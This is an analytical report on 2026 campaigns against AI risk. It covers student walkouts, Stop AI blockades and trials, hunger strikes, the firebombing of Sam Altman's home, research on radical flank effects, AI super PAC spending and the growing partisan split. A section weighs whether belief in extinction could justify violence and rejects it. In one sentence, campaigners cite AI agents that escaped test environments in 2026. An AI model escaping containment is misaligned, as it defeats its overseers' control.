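### Jobs, learning and extinction

The organisers prominently featured the extinction warnings of September 2026. On the walkout's web page, they quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Gao, and told readers that the people building AI "say it could kill us all". But they listed careers first and lives last in their own pledge, which was that people would not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits.

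The students reporters interviewed also talked mostly about careers and education. Ryan Dolinsky, a final-year student of mathematics, computer science and social sciences at SUNY Purchase, worried that AI would replace coding and other entry-level jobs that graduates usually apply for. Zoe Marks, also a final-year student, said that people could no longer write basic essays. Placards in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In Boston, the president of the state's largest teachers' union called for "Schools, not screens". Only one of the students quoted, a first-year at Fordham University who called AI dangerous and unregulated, came close to the argument about catastrophe.

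A few interviews and placards are too little to generalize from, but polls suggest the same thing. In the Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, more than said the same of immigration or of companies moving work abroad. Pew's 2026 survey found young adults increasingly wary of AI. The youngest respondents' ranking in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test suggests that fear of extinction may still matter more to the young than to their parents. No pollster seems to have asked students to choose among jobs, schooling, the climate and extinction as reasons to protest, so the order of the last three is unknown.

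The threat to jobs also gives young people a grievance specific to their generation, as climate change did. The school strikers could say that the old would escape the worst of global warming. That argument doesn't work for a superintelligence that might kill everyone, young and old, within ten years. But an employer who replaces trainees with software while keeping senior staff treats the generations differently, and a student can point to that without making any prediction about extinction.

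People who protest mainly because of extinction risk have instead come through people they know. An organiser wrote in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most of the crowd seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and that "virtually everyone" came because they knew someone else who was going. Posters and leaflets brought in very few. In principle, that should make it easier to recruit on campuses, where people have many friends nearby. Equally worried people may also be easier to recruit if they are young. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a study of about 2,000 people in Britain, found that younger respondents were more likely to engage in climate activism than older ones who were equally concerned.

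### Worried users

Students are also among the heaviest users of AI. A survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, reported by ThePrint, found that 57% of American college students used AI for their coursework at least once a week, and about one in five used it every day. Critics may call students hypocritical for demanding a freeze on AI while using chatbots to help with their essays.

The two are compatible, because a freeze would stop companies from developing more capable systems but leave today's chatbots in place. Many students also feel they have little choice but to use AI, because their classmates do, their university has paid for it and employers expect it. They can rely on a tool and still resent it, as Marks's remark about essays suggests.

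Heavy use of AI could still make students harder to recruit. They may warm to AI by using it, as the adults in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment did, and those who get better marks with a chatbot may come to like the company behind it. But young adults have become more wary over the four years that students have been using these tools, so familiarity has not reassured them overall. It may have made the threat to their jobs easier to believe, since they can see how much of a junior employee's work a chatbot can do.

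### Whether the cause needs a Thunberg

Jacob Coxon is the obvious candidate for the Greta Thunberg of AI activism, since he is young and reached a larger audience than any AI campaigner before him. However, only people who work at AI companies can do what he did, and each of them only once. Thunberg's first strike had a tiny audience, but any pupil in the world could repeat it the following Friday.

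Revanur comes closer in age and experience, and journalists have compared her to Thunberg, but she is known mainly for her work on legislation. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics studies on hold, has made the kind of sacrifice that climate activists admired in Thunberg, but few people outside the movement have heard of her.

The protests against ICE suggest that a movement can do without a famous spokesperson. Thousands of pupils walked out in early 2026, and most of their leaders, like the 17-year-old in San Jose, were known only at their own schools. Having a famous spokesperson also brings risks. Donald Trump and the broadcaster Piers Morgan mocked Thunberg, and Sabherwal and colleagues suggest that attacks like these may have put conservatives off. Losing conservatives would be especially harmful to a movement about AI risk, because the cause still has supporters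 in both American parties.

AI campaigners more clearly lack an action that spreads by itself. Irreplaceable called its walkout for a single Tuesday, so anyone who heard about it afterwards had no later date to join. A weekly protest would have given them one and would take little effort to try, though it might just as easily have drawn only two dozen people each week.

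## Hunger strikes, blockades and violence

Well before the walkout, some activists had concluded that a company can easily ignore two dozen people with placards. They turned to actions that need only a few participants, such as blocking a door or going on hunger strike. Nearly all of them have stayed nonviolent. But in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist, and in April 2026, according to prosecutors, a man tried to kill its chief executive.

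### Stop AI's blockades

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner started Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel about breaking the law. Both had been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said "I kicked them out," according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

Stop AI lists three blockades in September and October 2024, two at an OpenAI entrance and one on the road outside another office. On Saturday 22 February 2025, members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. KQED reported that the offices were closed that day. Police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

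The defendants admitted blocking the doors and hoped to use their trial as a platform. They planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. One requirement in California courts is that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, which is hard to argue because the police had just offered them one. In November 2025 a member of the defence team walked on stage during a public talk and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify. A court quashed it the following month.

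Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. About 20 members but only one news outlet came to a press conference before the trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Stop AI had predicted that a jury would consider the threat of extinction for the first time. The summary of the evidence in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* describes a chain, a padlock and a refusal to move. The jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 on four charges, including trespassing and unlawful assembly.

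Her punishment got more attention than her trial. In August, aged 69, she began a 14-day jail sentence, apparently becoming the first person to go to jail for protesting against the development of AI. Democracy Now! broadcast a statement she recorded there in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She warned in the statement that AI might kill everyone, but spent more of it on war, surveillance, jobs and suicides.

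Activists with other grievances have used similar tactics. *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how more than 30 students occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office to protest about jobs, water use and political influence. Police arrested 13 of them.

### Fasting outside the AI companies

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 after internal disputes, according to Morgan (2026). On 1 September he set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and stopped eating. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him and explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He also demanded that Anthropic stop developing AI and use its resources to negotiate an end to the race. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks to make a Florida mayor declare a climate emergency.

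Within days Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop only if its competitors did too, the same conditional pause that marchers in San Francisco demanded in 2026. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025) reports that he ended his fast after about a week because he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days.

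Neither company responded publicly. Trazzi told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that companies feel pressure when someone keeps "coming every day". The fasts did well as publicity, getting a few people coverage in Business Insider and The Verge at a time when PauseAI's London protests drew a few dozen people.

The hunger strikes failed as a form of pressure. The British government was responsible for the suffragettes it had imprisoned, so when they refused food, it had to choose between force-feeding them, releasing them and letting them die. Anthropic had no such responsibility for a man fasting on the pavement and could wait for him to stop.

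### The lockdown of November 2025

That autumn Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought people shut down when a message frightens them too much. Kirchner preferred the group's older style, which included a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". Members say he walked out of a planning meeting in November, came back to demand access to the group's money, and hit Hall several times when Hall refused. According to Hall, Kirchner also said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", and later apologised. The group expelled him.

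On 21 November Kirchner missed a court hearing over the blockades, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", while members of Stop AI told Morgan they knew of no specific threat. City Journal describes an emergency call about a man making threats near one office, but says it was unclear whether he was Kirchner. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial opened, so no court had tested any of these accounts.

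A day after the lockdown, Stop AI's members said publicly that they feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. PauseAI condemned his actions and said it had no connection with him.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious case was an attack on Altman's home on 10 April 2026. Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill him, threw a firebomb at the home and then tried to set fire to his AI company's premises (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026)). An outside gate at the home caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

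State prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder to the charges against the suspect. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) describes writings attributed to him about "our impending extinction". He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported. His lawyer says he was having an acute mental health crisis and that prosecutors have overcharged him, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*.

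Two days after the fire, someone in a car fired shots at or near the same house, and police arrested two people. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had meant to hit the house, so there isn't enough evidence to count the shooting as an attack over AI.

Moreno-Gama had some contact with both campaign groups. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

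Altman called for everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Local News Matters. *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring the violence. Elmore was flying to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and by the time she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the firebombing.

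### When radicals help moderates, and when they don't

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for how a movement's most confrontational members affect support for its moderates. Radicals may help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look dangerous. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had grown in the 1960s as Black protest became more militant.

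Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group can increase support for moderates in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group whose tactics and aims varied. Radical tactics by the second group, such as destroying property, increased support for the moderates, but radical aims did not. When the second group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderates as less radical, though their description had not changed, and identified with them more.

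Six experiments that Feinberg and Willer had published earlier with Chloe Kovacheff seem to show the opposite. People supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property. The two sets of results can both be right if a moderate group benefits from comparison with radicals only when people can tell the two apart. Otherwise, the moderate group may share the blame.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, which opposed new British oil and gas projects, spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate organisation, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from about 50%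 to 53%. A UN climate summit in the news that month could have made people more aware of both organisations, and the study had no comparison group that missed the protests.

Transformer reports a similar claim about Insulate Britain, whose 2021 roadblocks were unpopular. Cathy Rogers's group, Social Change Lab, credits the roadblocks with making home insulation a much more prominent issue. Insulate Britain said it had failed, but moderate groups already working on insulation gained influence, and policy changes followed. Much of this favourable evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Brent Simpson co-authored both the experiments and the Just Stop Oil study, and Rogers co-authored the latter.

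Violence seems to work differently from disruption. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in places near nonviolent protests. These protests did most to put civil rights on the agenda when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and public concern moved towards crime and order. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after Martin Luther King's murder, to separate the riots' effect from their causes, because rain keeps people off the streets but has no obvious link to their politics. He estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9% and probably decided that year's presidential election.

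### One movement to outsiders

None of these studies was about AI, and their encouraging findings may not apply to it. Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century before the M25 protests, so people could easily tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. PauseAI and Stop AI are both new and have similar names, and Goldman had to explain to Fortune's readers which was which. For now, most people who hear about a blockade or an attack probably don't know of a moderate AI group to compare it with.

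This would change if larger organisations took up the cause. People are unlikely to confuse National Nurses United, a partner in the October walkout, with people who chain doors shut. But unions have reputations to protect, so an attack could deter them from joining.

Wasow's figures don't apply directly to the firebombing either. He studied riots in more than a hundred cities, which voters could hardly avoid hearing about, while the firebombing involved one suspect. Elmore's experience does resemble the change of subject he described, since coverage shifted from her meetings in Congress to an attack. Still, there is little sign of lasting damage. Quinnipiac found almost the same views on whether AI does more harm than good in late September as in March, before the attack, and PauseAI UK reported tens of thousands of sign-ups that autumn, though neither figure measures what people think of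 protesters.

### Could a belief in extinction justify violence?

Kaufmyn told KQED that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that," she said, and asked what the listener would do. She chose to sit in front of a door. The worry is that someone else will justify killing by calculating how many lives it could save. There are more than eight billion people in the world, so if killing one person lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 lives on average.

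But if the killing raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the same number of lives would be lost, and it is more likely to raise the chance than to lower it. A company would replace its chief executive, and its competitors would carry on. Governments might start to treat everyone who warns about AI as a security threat, and the staff and politicians whose help a treaty needs would have good reason to keep away. So even someone who cared only about the odds of survival should reject violence.

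This practical reply depends on a forecast, and somebody desperate enough may make a different one. The moral reply is that killing people is wrong even when the killer has worked out that it would help, and anyone whose reasoning leads to murder has a strong reason to doubt that reasoning. At a vigil in December 2025, members of Stop AI prayed for the staff of AI companies and called their lives "sacred and important too".

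Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics often quote this as a call to violence. He was describing how states might enforce an international ban, and he has rejected violence by individuals, but a frightened reader may miss the distinction between state force and individual violence.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence, and cited Yudkowsky's insistence that extinction is imminent. Both cases partly support her argument. Friends said that Kirchner was under great strain and obsessed with the idea that AI would kill his sister, and the writings attributed to Moreno-Gama mention extinction. But Jain's poll suggests that tens of millions of American voters think extinction from AI is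 likely, and almost none of them have threatened anybody, so the belief alone is a weak predictor of violence. If the warnings are true, keeping quiet about them would also be dangerous.

Some activists accept part of Weiss-Blatt's point. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, urged others to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. A short deadline makes patient, lawful work seem pointless, and campaigners can warn of the danger without naming a year.

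Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it would be wrong to blame acts of violence on the groups' existence. He points out that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argues that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

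That only works for people who stay in contact. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and told Moreno-Gama that he would be banned from the forum if he talked about violence. Both decisions were reasonable and protected the group, but they also made it less likely to notice what either man did next. Since then, its organisers have taken advice from members of Extinction Rebellion on how activists can look after one another.

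## The opposition to the campaigns and the division between parties

Most opponents of the AI campaigns object for reasons unrelated to violence. Some think the danger is imaginary, and others think a pause would do more harm than good. Investors and executives who would lose money from strict rules have spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections. Fear of extinction has grown among liberals but not conservatives, and climate campaigners have found it hard to win national laws with only one party's support.

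### What the critics argue

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that forecasts of extinction are guesses presented as numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has either kind of evidence about AI and extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base restrictions on such forecasts.

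Campaigners reply that an unknown probability isn't necessarily a low one, and that governments prepared for nuclear war without past nuclear wars to learn from. They can also point to the AI agents that escaped test environments in 2026, though escaping a test environment is far less serious than causing extinction. The objection is strongest against expensive measures, because a government needs better evidence to halt an industry for years than to make companies submit to independent tests.

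Other critics accuse the companies of spreading alarm for profit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was using fear to win regulations that would shut out its competitors. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is powerful. But the companies don't all act as if they want strict rules. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a network that wants less of it. A pause would also stop both companies from developing the models they hope to sell next. Sacks's complaint is more plausible when applied to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. Legislators can reduce that problem by exempting small developers, as California did in SB 53.

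Some people on the left share this distrust of the companies but still take the danger seriously. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, took this position in *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement carried by Common Dreams. The group published it six days after Coxon's resignation, when the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People who hold this view think a warning can be both self-interested and true. They see the companies' warnings as a reason for outsiders to control AI, and they would be wary of any pause that the companies designed.

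Trump objects that a slowdown would give China the lead, Fortune reports. The industry makes a similar argument against state laws, saying that 50 different sets of rules would slow American developers and help China, according to The Next Web (2026). PauseAI's proposed treaty and the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants are meant to answer this objection, but both depend on China agreeing and on inspectors being able to detect violations.

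The two sides also disagree about what winning would mean, so people who agree about China can still disagree about a pause. It hardly matters which country builds a superintelligence first if nobody can control it. But if engineers can learn to control it as they go, the greater danger may be that an authoritarian government builds one first.

Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. PauseAI's exemption for narrow medical systems only partly answers this objection, because general-purpose models might produce cures too.

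The strength of Andreessen's argument depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one in ten of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million deaths that it could have prevented. With just over eight billion people alive, a rough calculation suggests that a one-year pause would still save more lives than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.7 points if AI could prevent every death. Andreessen's argument is therefore weak against a pause that gives researchers time to solve safety problems, but it is strong if companies would stop for a year and then carry on exactly as before, because people would have died for no gain in safety.

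Some critics say that the protests aren't spontaneous. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) mocked a small march past the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 September. Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued for years that a few billionaires, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for much of the work that spread fears of extinction. That is largely true of research institutes and policy groups, but much less true of the marchers, because PauseAI has had little money. The criticism fits election campaigns better than marches, because wealthy donors pay for most of the advertising on both sides.

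### The money in the midterms

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. Leading the Future, the biggest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Brockman and his wife are among its largest donors, as are Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the network believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should override state laws.

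Estimates of its funds vary with what people count. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, but that total includes Anthropic, which mostly funded the other side. Innovation Council Action, a newer group that also opposes regulation, has pledged about $100 million more.

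Leading the Future's main rival is Public First, which wants binding safety rules for the most advanced AI and also supports candidates from both parties. KERA News (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit in February. Anthropic did not allow the non-profit to spend the money on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's election campaigns, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Both networks accept some regulation and disagree mainly over whether Congress should stop the states from making their own rules.

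The Guardrails Alliance is smaller and more hostile to the industry. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June with money from technology workers, unions and parents. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. It aims to make the industry's support a liability for any politician who accepts it. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that it targeted Democrats as well as Republicans in competitive districts. Tomorrow Together, led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign and another organiser, used the same approach.

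Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million on candidates, compared with $27.9 million from groups that want lighter ones, according to Gage's count from federal records. The usual picture of a rich industry overwhelming a few poor campaigners therefore fits street protest but not the 2026 elections.

Super PACs can win elections without talking about AI. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence. Gober won the nomination, but Texans who voted for him weren't necessarily endorsing the network's views on AI. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, said that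 a major purpose of that spending was to send a message to candidates thinking of taking a side on regulation.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, over 13 times what PauseAI has spent since 2023. Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally from Bores's defeat.

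Leading the Future then became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres. Public Citizen was a partner in the October walkout, so Claypool isn't a neutral observer. The network may also have preferred to support likely winners, who could return the favour in Congress, and to save the rest of its money for 2028.

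| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost | Sataua |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican). Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost | Gage and Sataua |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost | White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* |
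| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won | Sataua |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost | White |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won | Sataua |
| California 34th district | Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | Gomez lost | Gage |

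In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". Gage says that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in the general election, but that is true only if Florida is left out, where its candidate won by about five points. All five candidates the Guardrails Alliance opposed in November lost, as did all six that Tomorrow Together targeted.

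These records mostly reflect voters' opinion of Republicans rather than of AI. The Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and most of the candidates whom the two groups opposed were Republicans. Public First's results are a better test because it supported candidates from both parties while making the same case for safety. The Democrats it supported won, but most of the Republicans lost. If voters had been rewarding candidates for supporting AI safety, those Republicans should have benefited too. Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to the Democratic wave, but it is only one race.

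Voters were clearer when asked only about data centres, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The elections could also change AI policy even if they were not about AI. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's money, and expects a strong AI law early in 2027. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

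### Worried on both sides, but not equally

YouGov found that the share of liberals who feared AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, who had been slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%, leaving a 17-point gap between the two groups.

In Associated Press and NORC polling from September 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans said that keeping AI under human control was highly important. Almost anyone can support human control, whatever they think about extinction, so this agreement can obscure the division between the parties. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans. Worry can be common in both parties even as the gap between them grows.

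The size of the gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In another YouGov survey, about technology of any kind ending humanity, the gap was only nine points, 46% to 37%. Political alignment made no significant difference to overall concern about AI in Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey. Some of the division may be less than a year old, although a measure of overall concern could miss a split over extinction alone.

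It might seem reassuring for campaigners that conservatives haven't become less worried. But that is roughly how the division over climate change began.

### How climate change became partisan

While running for president in 1988, George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. Climate change was then no more a Democratic cause than a Republican one. As late as 1997, about half of Democrats and almost as many Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the share had risen to about three-quarters among Democrats and fallen to about four in ten among Republicans, the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright reported in *A Widening Gap* (2008). The gap grew at first mainly because Democrats became more worried.

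Industry campaigns helped keep Republicans from supporting action on climate change. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions, and conservative think tanks published doubts about the science. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute helped draft a plan to persuade journalists and the public that climate science was uncertain. A few years later the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate. Opponents also objected that limits would not bind China and other developing countries, and a similar argument about China is now made against limits on AI. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones.

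Most people don't read climate science, so they take cues from politicians they trust and sometimes react against those they distrust. Al Gore, Bill Clinton's vice-president, became the best-known climate campaigner, above all through the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Democratic politicians featured prominently in climate coverage and that Republicans' doubts grew in response to Democrats' messages. If that is right, publicity from prominent Democrats such as Gore made it easier for Republicans to reject climate change.

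Republican leaders turned against climate policy gradually. John McCain ran for president in 2008 with a plan to cap emissions. But in 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted the science and wanted to tax carbon, lost his primary by a wide margin. Other Republicans learned from his defeat that agreeing with Democrats on climate could end their careers.

### Whether AI is going the same way

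Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry's political spending to that of the oil industry. The comparison fits the industries' spending better than their public statements. Oil companies publicly questioned a danger that some of their own scientists had predicted, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have told the public that AI could be catastrophic. That makes it harder for a Republican leader to dismiss the danger as an invention of the left.

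Trump's "hoax" remark on 14 September reused a word he had long applied to climate change. Within three weeks he had created an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

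In two months, Trump had moved from denying the danger to acknowledging some of it while opposing strong rules. A Republican who looks to him for guidance could now worry about AI without being disloyal, but would have less reason to support a law against it. Trump's shift probably does not explain why conservatives remain about as worried as in 2023, because YouGov measured their views before most of these statements. He may also have less influence on views of AI than on views of other subjects, since 67% of Americans disapprove of how he has handled it.

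Other prominent Republicans, including Ted Cruz and Steve Bannon, have taken the danger more seriously than he has. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and a Democrat, Senator Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to government testing. Climate campaigners also once had Republican allies, but lost most of them when primary voters turned against the cause. So far no Republican seems to have lost a seat because of concern about AI.

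Religious leaders could help keep the issue out of party politics, because many conservatives trust them more than they trust scientists or Democrats. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of the challenge AI poses to human dignity and work. The same month, two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump supporting AI that cures diseases but opposing the development of machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. Clearer Thinking found that spirituality was one of only two personal traits that noticeably predicted concern about AI, though the effect was small. Churches also have the local networks that AI campaigners lack, but few congregations have organised around the subject.

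Democratic candidates in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). This is the strongest sign that AI is becoming a partisan issue. The advertisements matched the public's anger with the industry that year. But if Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, Republicans may come to dislike the cause because Democrats have adopted it. Most of the groups behind the October walkout already lean left.

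Campaigners still need Republican support. Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A strong AI law would then need votes from at least four Republican senators, and the vote would give the party's supporters a clearer cue than anything Trump said that autumn.

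## Whether mass protest changed nuclear and climate policy

No campaign against AI catastrophe has yet won a national law, so evidence on whether mass protest can win one has to come from older causes. AI campaigners' favourite example is the nuclear freeze movement. When Irreplaceable recruited for its October walkout, it told readers that experts had called a freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then stepped back from the brink. The crowd was huge, though possibly well under a million, and the two governments did later give up thousands of missiles, but historians disagree about how much the protest contributed to that.

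### Fallout and the test-ban treaty

The earlier campaign against nuclear testing has a stronger claim to have changed policy. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and in 1959 strontium-90, which collects in bone, began to appear in American wheat and milk, as Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984).

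Scientists gave the early warnings. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling sent the United Nations a petition for a nuclear test ban from himself and 9,234 other scientists, according to Oregon State University, which keeps his papers. Campaigners then found ways for people without scientific training to take part. From 1959, researchers in St Louis, Missouri, collected baby teeth to look for traces of fallout, gathering 320,000 over 12 years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

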